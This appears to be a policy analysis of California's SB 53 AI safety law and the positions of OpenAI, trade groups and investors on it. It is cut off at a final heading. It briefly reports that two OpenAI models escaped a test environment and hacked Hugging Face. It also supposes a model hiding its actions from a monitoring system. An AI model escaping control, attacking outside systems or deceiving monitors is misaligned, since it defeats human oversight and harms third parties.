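OpenAI left a much fuller record. On 11 August 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom about state regulation of frontier models. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), did not name SB 53, but the bill was before the Assembly at the time, and Transformer and GovTech both treated the letter as a response to it.

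Lehane asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with the state's requirements if it had signed a "parallel regulatory framework", such as the EU's Code of Practice, or entered into a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The EU's code is voluntary and helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the EU AI Act. CAISI tests frontier models for the US government.

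OpenAI had announced the previous week that it would sign the Code, and it had committed to working with CAISI on tests of capabilities relevant to national security. Under Lehane's proposal, it could therefore have complied with SB 53 from the first day without publishing anything under it. Meta had not signed the Code, according to Transformer, so it would have needed a federal agreement to get the same treatment.

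Lehane mainly argued that separate state rules would duplicate work. A developer might have to describe the same tests to regulators in Brussels, Washington and Sacramento, who might each want different details. He also argued that national bodies could conduct reviews that a state "simply cannot do", because some tests require sensitive information and expertise in national security. He added that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would gain if inconsistent rules slowed their American competitors.

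Duplication does burden developers, though SB 53 reduces it by letting them put the required information in documents they already publish. The point about testing is less relevant to the bill, because SB 53 never gave California the job of testing models. The federal government could test them without duplicating the state's work.

Lehane also asked the state to protect startups from compliance costs and from a "liability regime" that might push them out of California. The next day, OpenAI (2025) wrote in a post about the letter that large firms could absorb such costs but early-stage teams often could not. SB 53 already partly addressed this concern with its revenue threshold and lighter penalties.

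### A "CEQA for AI innovation"

Lehane warned that California might inadvertently create a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". CEQA is a 1970 state law that requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Opponents can sue if they think the study is inadequate, and the lawsuits can delay construction for years. In its post, OpenAI blamed CEQA for making it "dramatically harder" to build housing, and attributed this to a poor understanding of the law's broader effects.

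Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, compared SB 53 to CEQA, which he wrote had looked like a simple requirement but led to long legal battles that hobbled the state. He said AI companies opposed SB 53 as a first step down a slippery slope, although OpenAI was the only opposing developer he named.

The comparison with CEQA describes SB 53 poorly. CEQA delays construction because a public agency must finish its review before a project can go ahead, and because private opponents can challenge the review in court. SB 53 has no approval step, and only the Attorney General can seek penalties for a missing or misleading document.

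The comparison with CEQA is more useful as a warning that laws can expand. In 1972 the California Supreme Court extended CEQA to private projects that need a public permit, which made the law far more important than it had first appeared. Lawmakers could similarly add requirements to SB 53, and OpenAI asked them to do so a year after Lehane's warning.

### What California agreed to recognise

SB 53 contains a provision for recognising federal rules, but it is much narrower than Lehane's request and covers only incident reporting. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the federal rules must be at least as strict as the state's and must be intended to assess and mitigate catastrophic risk.

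| | OpenAI's request, August 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| What can replace state rules | The EU Code or a similar framework, or a safety agreement with a federal agency | Federal laws, regulations or guidance |
| Minimum standard | None stated | At least as strict as the state's rules |
| State duties it would replace | All requirements for frontier developers | Incident reporting |
| What the developer must do | Sign | Follow the federal rules |
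| Who decides | Nobody, since signing is enough | The Office of Emergency Services |

Under Lehane's proposal, a developer would comply with California's law if it had signed a qualifying agreement, such as one letting CAISI test whether its models could help with biological weapons. It would still comply if it then stopped publishing its frontier AI framework. Under SB 53, the developer would be in violation whatever CAISI's tests found, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty.

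### Miles Brundage's criticism

Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, attacked the letter on X on 1 September 2025. The blogger thezvi, a severe critic of OpenAI's lobbying, reproduced the thread in *OpenAI #14* and also attributed an annotated copy of the letter to Brundage.

Brundage mainly objected that Lehane had treated very different commitments as interchangeable. He described the EU Code as part of "imperfect but real regulation", but a federal agreement as a voluntary promise to run some tests with a friendly agency. He thought neither matched SB 53, which he considered stronger than the Code on public transparency. He wrote that the Code mostly has companies share information with regulators and customers, and only encourages publication. Transformer also reported that companies signing the Code must write safety frameworks and model cards but need not publish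 them in full.

The letter supports this criticism. Lehane argued that the Code created requirements similar to many that California was considering, but he did not compare individual duties or propose any minimum content for a federal agreement. A company that sincerely wanted one set of rules could still have asked for a test of equivalence, like the one in the enacted provision.

Brundage was less persuasive on some other points. He saw vague threats that companies would slow their product releases or leave California, but Lehane had mentioned only startups leaving, and only in connection with liability rules. Brundage also suspected that OpenAI's real strategy was to "make number of bills go down", partly because he thought OpenAI had never set out coherent principles for a federal law. His inference was reasonable at the time, but a letter asking for leniency is not enough to show whether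 OpenAI wanted no regulation or only less duplication.

### The subpoena to Encode

After the signing, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", according to Fortune. Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that the company had "worked to improve" SB 53. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that this phrase helped prompt Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, to give his own account of what OpenAI had done.

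Calvin wrote on X on 10 October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time in August to deliver a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode, which had three full-time employees, also received one. OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its litigation with Elon Musk, who was suing the company over its nonprofit mission and governance. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments.

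Calvin said OpenAI had used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics while the Legislature was still debating SB 53. He also said Musk did not fund Encode and had nothing to do with the bill. He waited to make the accusation until Newsom had signed the bill because he did not want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from its merits. Encode objected to the subpoena and handed over no documents.

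Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied the same day. He said Encode had inserted itself into active litigation without fully disclosing its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He said subpoenas were a routine way to find out. He also wrote about the bill, "We did not oppose SB53; we provided comments for harmonization with other standards."

Kwon also published the subpoena's nine requests, which thezvi transcribed in *OpenAI #15*. Most concern Musk, Encode's funding, or OpenAI's structure and ownership. The seventh covers "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", including but not limited to any coordination with Musk. Kwon replied that lawyers commonly begin with "all" and then negotiate a narrower request. Calvin said OpenAI never responded to Encode's objection, but Kwon said that lawyers for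 the two sides had spoken and that the exchanges were civil.

The seventh request confirms Calvin's central factual claim, that OpenAI demanded his private communications about a bill that would regulate it while that bill was pending. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI meant to intimidate him. Kwon's explanation does not account for the breadth of the request, since a company worried about Musk could have asked only about Musk's role in the bill. But Encode had chosen to file a brief in the case and could expect some questions about its connections to Musk.

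OpenAI sent a similar subpoena to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another registered supporter of SB 53. Johnston said his group had not been involved in Musk's lawsuit. Kwon said this subpoena did not mention the bill, and its requests covered OpenAI's restructuring and investors. That suggests OpenAI was pursuing critics of its restructuring more broadly, and that SB 53 was one part of its dispute with Encode. The requests do little to support Kwon's claim that the subpoenas were a routine part of the Musk case.

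Some of the criticism came from within OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and said there were many ways to engage productively on a bill like SB 53. Helen Toner, a former board member, praised some of the company's safety work but condemned "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work.

Kwon's statement that OpenAI did not oppose SB 53 is accurate if opposing a bill means formally registering opposition to it. But it is misleading about the August letter, because Lehane's proposal would have let OpenAI meet every requirement in the bill through agreements it had already made or announced. It is more accurate to say that OpenAI sought to weaken the bill than that it opposed or improved it. The final law does offer a clearer route to harmonisation with federal rules, as Lehane wrote on LinkedIn, but only for incident reports.

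### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

In 2026 OpenAI began to promote state laws as the basis for a national standard. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published on 15 July, Lehane (2026) called this "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that Congress can later adopt. He wanted those laws to require a safety framework with public risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. Lawmakers had removed the audit requirement from SB 53 in September 2025. As in his 2025 letter, Lehane wanted states to leave national security and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

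OpenAI supported some regulation, but in April 2026 it also backed a state bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*.

In July, two of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident, though SB 53 did not require it to, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend the law so that developers would have to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety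 laws* reported.

The request led to a new version of the argument about regulatory capture. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, said that the extra staff and monitoring could create a "moat" around established companies. He also thought the safeguards might be necessary, and saw no contradiction between the two views. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

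Whether the proposal would create a moat depends on which developers have to comply. If California applied the new duties only to large frontier developers, OpenAI and a few rivals of similar size would have to meet them. If it applied them to every frontier developer, a young company with little revenue would have to monitor its training runs as soon as it trained a model above the threshold.

Calvin welcomed the specific request because many policymakers still did not realise that a model could be dangerous before its release, and it helped to hear this from OpenAI. But he found the company's statement that it supported SB 53 "a little funny" given its earlier conduct. According to The Next Web, OpenAI did not support the bill until after Newsom signed it. Brundage wrote in the Guardian that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race while fighting "commonsense guardrails".

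### The four endorsements of September 2026

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI formally endorsed four more California bills. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, described them as follows:

- SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 would create registration, independence and transparency requirements for AI auditors.
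- SB 1119 would require age checks, risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children and teenagers use.
- AB 1864 would make companies that synthesise genes, and manufacturers of benchtop synthesis equipment, follow federal screening standards to guard against AI-enabled biological threats.

Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills. He said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. In the same post, he listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", without mentioning that this support came after the signing.

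The biggest change from the 2025 letter concerns SB 813. In 2025, Lehane argued that California should defer to the national bodies best equipped to review frontier models, and as late as July 2026 he was warning states against technical reviews. In September he still preferred a federal requirement for independent assessments, but wrote that California could help build the system if Washington did not act. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in its 2026 analysis that SB 813 would create a state commission to set standards for auditors' assessments of AI systems. It also noted that California did not yet require independent audits of AI.

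Of the bills OpenAI endorsed, only SB 1119 clearly puts new duties on a company like OpenAI. As Lehane described the others, AB 1405 regulates auditors, AB 1864 regulates gene-synthesis businesses, and SB 813 creates a system for recognising assessors. He did not mention any duty for developers to hire those assessors. OpenAI had already written to Newsom on 28 August to support SB 1119. In that letter, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), the company specifically backed independent audits and said that ChatGPT for Teens already put several of the bill's protections into practice.

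OpenAI supported requirements in other states that go beyond SB 53. Lehane said the company had backed Illinois's SB 315, which requires developers to have key disclosures independently verified, and independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. Those positions are hard to reconcile with a strategy of opposing all state rules, which Brundage had suspected a year earlier.

OpenAI announced its support on 9 September, after all four California bills had passed the Legislature, so by then the endorsements could influence only Newsom's decision. The Assembly had approved SB 813 by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, which now lists the bill as law.

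## What did the trade associations object to, and does the text bear them out?

Trade associations opposed SB 53 more openly than any frontier developer did. For the hearing on 11 September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed five business groups as opposed: Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Los Angeles County Business Federation and the Business Software Alliance (listed as the Business Software Association). Four more took the position "oppose unless amended", meaning they would drop their opposition if the bill were changed in ways they specified: the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), TechNet and the Insights Association.

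The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) had been much harsher about SB 1047. In its *Floor Alert* (2024), CalChamber's coalition "strongly" opposed that bill and argued that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix it. A year later, in a joint letter about SB 53, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet thanked Wiener for recent amendments and listed what they still wanted.

The list of opponents may overstate resistance to the final bill. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the amendments of 5 September. In its letter of 21 August, for instance, BSA objected to several provisions that lawmakers later removed.

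### Which developers belonged to the associations?

The Business Software Alliance's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists OpenAI and Microsoft among the group's members. OpenAI therefore belonged to a group that formally opposed the bill, although the company registered no position of its own. Google and Amazon had a similar connection to Chamber of Progress, which they help fund.

Anthropic was not on BSA's list, but it may have belonged to another group that opposed the bill it endorsed. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53* described the reactions of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, then noted that CCIA and Chamber of Progress counted "some of those companies" as members, without specifying which.

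### Objections that lawmakers had already met

Many complaints in the associations' July and August 2025 letters no longer applied by the September hearing. The table compares the main complaints with the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). "Coalition" means CalChamber and the groups that signed its July letter.

| Objection in July or August | Enacted law |
|---|---|
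| BSA: outside audits are premature because auditors lack agreed standards | No audits |
| Coalition: the Attorney General should not decide which developers the law covers | The Legislature decides |
| Coalition: developers must describe their safety measures "in specific detail" | Developers describe their approach |
| BSA: a clerical error that gives an employee access to model weights is a reportable incident | Unauthorised access counts only if it results in death or injury |
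| BSA and coalition: merely assisting in a cyberattack counts as a dangerous capability | The model must carry out the attack without meaningful human oversight |
| Coalition: transparency reports duplicate model cards | A model card can serve as the report |
| Coalition: false statements should be illegal only if intentional, or at least reckless | Statements made in good faith and with reasonable grounds are exempt |

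The last objection succeeded only in part, because a careless false statement can still break the law. Some other objections misdescribed the bill. In a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in July, Chamber of Progress attacked a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold". SB 53 had no such threshold, though SB 1047 did. The $100 million figure that the committee was adding to SB 53 referred to annual revenue.

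The trade associations responded to the amended bill in their joint letter of September. They thought existing law made the whistleblower rules unnecessary, and they raised five other main objections.

### Company revenue or model risk?

The associations first argued that SB 53 should regulate models by risk, regardless of the developer's size. They cited DeepSeek as a small company with a highly capable model, and quoted the working group's statement that generic thresholds based on the developer "seem to be generally undesirable". The working group had warned that a size test could miss small developers and also catch "massive, established companies in other industries" that were only exploring AI.

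The quotation is accurate, and it is awkward for the bill's supporters. In July the committee justified adding a revenue test by citing the working group's doubts about relying on computing power alone, but the group had also warned against a revenue test.

In *More on SB 53* (2025), Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, estimated how many established companies a revenue test might catch. The law counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. About 9,100 US companies, including banks, hospital systems, retailers and manufacturers, had sales above $500 million in 2024.

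The computing test excludes almost all of these companies from the law. Revenue matters only if a company trains frontier models itself. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue can license a frontier model and adapt it for customer service without taking on any duties. If ten of the 9,100 companies trained models above the threshold, the law would cover about 0.1% of them.

Chilson also expected nearly all companies outside the AI industry to license models regardless of SB 53, because building one is so expensive and difficult. He still thought the law would discourage a few from building their own, but the cost of a training run is likely to matter far more to that decision than the cost of the reports.

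His other economic argument is that thresholds distort growth by giving companies just below the line a reason to stay there. He cited France's rules for firms with 50 or more employees. Suppose the full duties under SB 53 cost $4 million a year, and a developer with $499 million in revenue is offered a $20 million contract. At a 20% profit margin, the contract would earn $4 million, all of which would go to the new duties. A developer that expected to stay the same size might decline it. But companies train frontier models in the hope of growing far beyond $500 million, and they would have to keep turning away business to stay below the line.

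Chilson also warned that large companies could pay smaller, exempt ones to do the regulated work. SB 53 partly prevents this by adding together the revenues of companies under common control, so a large company can't avoid the full duties by training its model in a subsidiary. An independent lab with little revenue would still have only the lighter duties if it trained a model for a large client. But the client might have the full duties, because the definition of a developer includes anyone who "initiated the training".

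The main argument for the revenue threshold is that it protects competition. Chilson, who opposed the bill, acknowledged that compliance is expensive and that exempting smaller firms could keep the law from shielding established companies from competitors. Revenue is also fairly easy to establish, since a company knows last year's figure before it starts a training run and outsiders can often check it. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions with these qualities when it recommends updates.

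In July the coalition had suggested that the law instead anticipate national or international benchmarks for what models can do. Such tests would track risk more closely than revenue does. However, a developer might not learn whether the law covered its model until after training and testing it, and no agreed benchmarks existed yet.

The associations and Chilson are right that the revenue test has little to do with safety. As Chilson put it, a model of this size is no safer when a lean startup trains it. But the associations exaggerated when they wrote that SB 53 covered such models only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue. Frontier developers below that threshold still have the lighter duties, though these don't include the framework or the risk summaries, the documents most useful for judging the danger.

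Removing the revenue test would not necessarily bring in a company like DeepSeek. A developer that builds a powerful model with fewer than 10^26 operations has no duties under SB 53, however much it earns. To cover such a developer, lawmakers would have to lower or replace the computing threshold. The associations had criticised that threshold too, so their position was consistent, but in their September letter they blamed the revenue test for an omission that the computing threshold can cause by itself.

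Chilson advised companies not to count on the exemption lasting. He pointed to the Legislature's finding that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risk in the future, and he expected lawmakers to narrow or remove the exemption as soon as they had the votes.

### Who is responsible for a modified model?

Companies often adapt models that others have trained. The associations wanted SB 53 to state that the original developer has no duties for a model that an unaffiliated company has substantially modified. Chilson explained that the bill requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report for "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" but does not specify who must have modified it. If the weights are public, the original developer may not know that a modified version exists.

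The text gives the original developer a good defence. A frontier developer's duty to publish applies when it deploys a model, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party. If someone else modifies the model and releases the new version, that person has deployed it. Chilson suggested adding one sentence to make this explicit. Lawmakers did not add it, so developers have to rely on the definitions.

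The stranger usually has no duties either, because a company counts as a frontier developer only on the basis of computing power it uses itself. The law's definition supports Chilson on this point, although a reader disputed it in a comment on Chilson's post. After July, the Legislature also changed the rule for counting later modifications, which now refers to those "the developer applies".

Under this reading, if a startup fine-tunes an open model and publishes the result, nobody has to produce a transparency report on it. The law is more likely to leave no one responsible for modified models than to give the original developers too much responsibility, which is what the associations feared.

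The requirement to report incidents is less clear. A frontier developer must report incidents involving "its frontier models", and a court could decide that a modified copy still belongs in that category. The coalition had complained in July that developers cannot monitor systems they do not control. The deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so developers do not have to search for incidents. But a developer that read in the news about a fatal accident involving a modified copy of its model would have to decide whether to report it. The associations' request for clarification was reasonable here, especially for companies that release their weights.

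### Trade secrets and sensitive reports

In July the coalition compared the required safety disclosures to a bank publishing where its security cameras are, what routines its guards follow and when it empties the vault. BSA warned of a "roadmap for bad actors". These warnings had some merit when the bill required developers to describe their testing and mitigations in specific detail. They are much weaker against the enacted law, which largely lets developers decide how much detail to give.

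SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material. The associations would have preferred an exemption for confidential information, with no need to justify each redaction. Chamber of Progress added that the justification could reveal something sensitive. The law accounts for this risk by requiring developers to explain a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". The associations did not get the broader right they requested in July to redact any confidential or proprietary information, even if it is not a trade secret.

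By September the trade associations were most worried about the confidential summaries that large developers must send to the Office of Emergency Services, describing the risks from using their models internally. The associations said reporting every three months was unnecessary and wanted "ironclad safeguards" against hackers and foreign governments. But three months is only the default, and the office must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. One provision lets the office pass incident reports and employees' disclosures to other government bodies, but it does not mention these summaries.

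The associations had a legitimate concern about security. Summaries from several leading developers in one state office would be an attractive target, and a legal duty to protect the files cannot guarantee that nobody will steal them. Their claim that the working group had warned against "this level of disclosure" was less convincing. The passage they quoted allows general public disclosure of risks and advises care with specific details about concrete vulnerabilities. It contains no objection to giving a government office a confidential summary.

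### Fifteen days to report an incident

The associations argued that a developer might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days, and that the deadline should allow time for an investigation. They had made the same argument in July in almost the same words. By September the bill allowed a developer to file an amended report if it learned more, which largely resolved the objection.

The first report can also be brief. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A company can usually provide this before finishing its investigation. The deadline is also much longer than the 72 hours in the version of New York's RAISE Act that the committee used for comparison.

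BSA raised a stronger objection in August. The reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, but the law does not define discovery. It could mean the day the developer first suspects an incident, the day it has good reason to believe one occurred, or the day it confirms one.

The meaning of "discovery" matters most when a model deceives its developer, because deception counts as an incident only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Suppose engineers notice on 1 March that a model has hidden its actions from a monitoring system, but need until 25 March to establish how serious this is. The report is due by 16 March if discovery means first noticing the behaviour, or by 9 April if it means establishing the risk. A cautious developer can file by the earlier date and amend the report later, but it may report events that turn out not to qualify.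 BSA had warned of this kind of over-reporting.

### A $1 million penalty and no time to fix mistakes

The associations wrote that SB 53 imposed a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error. The $1 million is a maximum, and a court is unlikely to order anything close to that for a report filed a week late if the delay caused no harm.

They were right, however, that the law has no "right to cure", a period in which a company can correct a violation without paying a penalty. They had asked for at least 60 days. The July version of the bill included a more limited right of this kind, along with penalties that rose with the seriousness of the violation:

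| Violation by a large developer | Maximum in July 2025 | Maximum in the enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no material danger | $10,000, or nothing for a first violation corrected within 30 days of notice | $1 million |
| Knowing but without such danger, or unknowing with it | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with material danger, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with material danger, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

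The September amendments, usually described as a reduction in penalties, did reduce them for the most serious violations, but for minor ones they raised the maximum a hundredfold and abolished the 30-day correction period. A developer that published a report late by mistake could have avoided a penalty under the July version by acting promptly, but under the enacted law it has to rely on the Attorney General's restraint or the court's judgement. This is the associations' strongest objection to the final text, and lawmakers could have met it by keeping the July version's lowest penalty tier.

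The practical stakes are small, because even the maximum is a tiny share of a large frontier developer's revenue.

### Paperwork or harm?

Chamber of Progress made a more basic criticism of the law's design. A policy analyst for the group, quoted by Albergotti, argued that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm" and created a "compliance minefield without clear standards".

The first part is largely accurate, since a developer can face a penalty under SB 53 even if its model has hurt no one. But breaking a published safety commitment or misleading the public about catastrophic risk is more than a paperwork failure.

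A disclosure law is supposed to give outsiders information early enough to act on it, so it has to penalise missing information before any harm occurs. After a disaster that killed more than 50 people, a fine of up to $1 million would also do little to compensate the victims or deter the next company.

Chamber of Progress also opposed SB 1047, which had tied its largest penalties to actual harm or imminent danger. According to Transformer, the group was among the critics who warned that SB 1047's liability provisions would stifle small companies. Opposing both bills would be consistent if the group considered catastrophic risk too speculative to regulate, and its July letter did call the bill's scenarios hypothetical. But lawmakers can learn little from its criticism of SB 53 about what kind of enforcement it would accept.

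The complaint about unclear standards has more substance. SB 53 penalises a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", but it does not specify how much detail a framework needs to be compliant. A company could cover all ten required topics in two vague pages and reasonably believe it had complied, but the Attorney General might disagree. This vagueness also gives developers most of their freedom under SB 53, and a clearer standard would probably require them to disclose more.

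## Why did venture investors oppose a law that exempts most startups?

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a large venture capital firm, was the most prominent investor to criticise SB 53. It lobbies for startups and small developers, which it calls "Little Tech". The trade associations mostly wanted changes to particular provisions, but a16z objected to any state regulating how companies develop AI models.

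Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, said SB 53 included "some thoughtful provisions" for startups. But according to Tech Policy Press, he also said that regulating development "risks squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players". He told Reuters that the "biggest danger" was the precedent of states taking the lead in governing a national market. In the same comment, which GovTech reprinted, he said startups lacked the resources to navigate "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes". *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime* reported that he wanted states to target harmful uses of AI through consumer protection laws and similar safeguards.

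The American Innovators Network took a similar position. Andreessen Horowitz and the startup accelerator Y Combinator launched this lobbying group in April 2025, according to Axios' *Little Tech launches new policy coalition* (2025). In the group's *"Little Tech" Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025), its director, Vanessa Day, said the group shared the bill's aim of making AI more transparent but feared a patchwork of state rules for models. The group had been more critical of New York's RAISE Act, sending lawmakers there a memo opposing it, according to Route Fifty's *'Little tech' lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025).

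The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not list either investor or their lobbying group among SB 53's registered opponents. Their known opposition was public criticism, mostly from the days around the signing.

### An exemption that successful startups outgrow

Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, explained in September 2025 why the firm distrusts laws aimed at a few large companies. On *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, an a16z podcast with McCune about AI policy in general, he said people often tried to reassure him that a proposal "just applies to three or five companies". This did not reassure him, because a16z wants many companies to compete at the frontier. McCune recalled Biden administration officials telling the firm that only two or three companies would be able to compete in AI, and that the government should therefore control them tightly.

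The firm's business model gives it another reason to care about the law. Perault said its funds run for ten years, and a venture fund earns most of its returns from the few startups that become very large. A company whose $5 million in annual revenue doubled every year would pass SB 53's $500 million threshold in the seventh year. The law could therefore exempt the company today but cover it before the fund closes, if the company also trains a frontier model.

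But the company would have no duties, or only the lighter ones, until its seventh year, when it could afford the full duties. If those cost $4 million a year, the illustrative figure used earlier, they would take about 0.6% of that year's $640 million revenue.

The firm argues more broadly that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI, not its development. Under this approach, a state would prosecute someone who used a model to commit fraud, but would not require the developer to publish a safety plan. Perault accepted that existing law was probably only a starting point. But he compared acting before harm occurs to punishing someone because a test predicts they will commit a crime.

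That comparison does not fit SB 53 well. The law penalises large developers for breaking their disclosure duties or their own commitments, not because a model might cause harm. A use-based approach also does little when no human intends the harm. For example, no criminal user directed the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. SB 53 covers models that evade their developer's control.

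### The firm's constitutional argument

On 2 September 2025, the day of the Assembly's first round of September amendments, a16z published a legal case against many state AI laws. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argued that several of these laws might violate the US Constitution. Jai Ramaswamy is the firm's chief legal and policy officer. The paper never names SB 53. Its main examples are:

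- California's AB 1018, a bill that would make developers test for discriminatory effects and pay for outside audits;
- New York's RAISE Act, which at the time was awaiting the governor's decision;
- Colorado's SB 205, a law on algorithmic discrimination.

Courts have long inferred from Congress's power to regulate commerce between states that states may not burden such commerce too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. Perault and Ramaswamy conclude from it that Congress's failure to act gives states no extra power over AI.

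The doctrine bars states from discriminating against businesses from other states, imposing burdens on interstate commerce that clearly exceed the local benefits, or regulating conduct that takes place entirely outside their borders. Few AI bills discriminate openly, so the paper relies on the other two prohibitions.

The test for excessive burdens comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 Supreme Court case, which held that a burden on interstate commerce is unconstitutional if it is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. Arizona had ordered a cantaloupe grower to pack its melons inside the state, mainly so that they would carry Arizona's name. The grower would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000. The Court struck down the order.

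In 2023 the Supreme Court made such challenges harder to win. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, it upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even when farmers raise the pigs in other states. Perault and Ramaswamy stress that these farmers could change all their farms, set some aside for California, or stop selling there, and that they could pass at least some of the cost on to consumers.

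The paper then argues that AI developers have fewer choices than pig farmers. A company that publishes an open model cannot keep it out of one state. Many AI products are free, so their developers have no price to raise. And a company can't easily limit a safety plan or an audit to its business in one state, because the same model serves every state.

Perault and Ramaswamy also argue that safety protocols, audits and disclosures may not make anyone safer, since a malicious developer could complete all the paperwork and still release a harmful product. They add that assessing catastrophic harm might divert a small company from fixing more common safety problems.

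They write that four dissenting justices in the pork case would have struck the law down, but the dissenters would only have sent the case back for a lower court to apply the *Pike* test. The case was also closer than the paper suggests, because Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the dissenters that the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. She voted for California because she thought judges could not weigh money against the moral benefit of humane farming.

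### Does the argument work against SB 53?

The paper lists five factors that affect whether a state law survives. SB 53 looks vulnerable on some of them:

| Factor | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Costs that clearly exceed local benefits | Mostly the cost of documents that several large developers already published |
| Reach into other states | Covers developers above the threshold wherever they train, with no express limit to California |
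| Harm beyond financial cost | Requires no change to a model, but compels companies to publish statements |
| Disruption of trade between states | Does not stop models crossing state lines |
| Ways to avoid the cost | Leaving California might not help, but large developers can raise prices |

A challenger's strongest argument concerns the law's geographical reach. As written, SB 53 could apply to a company that trains a frontier model in Texas and has no customers in California. A court might avoid this problem by interpreting the law to cover only developers with some connection to California. Reach alone is unlikely to invalidate the law, because in the pork case the Supreme Court refused to strike down a law merely for changing how companies behave elsewhere. Perault and Ramaswamy point out that some courts still enforce a geographical limit, and cite a 2025 decision against a Minnesota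 law on drug prices. But that law controlled the price of sales in other states, and SB 53 does not control any transactions.

In a16z's *Who Regulates AI?*, Ramaswamy said his biggest concern was that states would set different standards for training. Training a model takes months and is expensive, so even a large company could not train a separate version for each state. One state's standard would therefore become the national one. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law, a guest on the same podcast, compared this to letting California redesign every car engine. He mentioned SB 53 as an example of an onerous state law, "depending on who you ask".

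SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they test their models and then do what they have published, like engine manufacturers, to use Frazier's comparison, that must publish and follow their own testing procedures. It does not set a training standard, and a developer can use the same document in every state.

The costs also look modest compared with the $290 million to $348 million that the dissenting justices cited in the pork case, which the pork producers still lost. If ten large developers each spent $4 million a year on compliance, the total would be $40 million. Many of the companies that would pay under SB 53, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are headquartered in California, so the state has less reason to ignore their costs than if they were all based elsewhere.

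Frazier made the more political objection that people in other states have to live with California's AI rules but cannot vote there. The same is true of the pork law that the Court upheld, so a Commerce Clause challenge to SB 53 would probably fail.

A free-speech challenge could be more serious because SB 53 works almost entirely by making companies publish information. A ruling that it unlawfully compels speech would remove most of the law. Perault and Ramaswamy mention recent decisions by a federal appeals court that found social media disclosure laws burdened companies' speech. They count this among the burdens weighed in the *Pike* test and leave the separate free-speech question aside.

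### The missing evidence on costs

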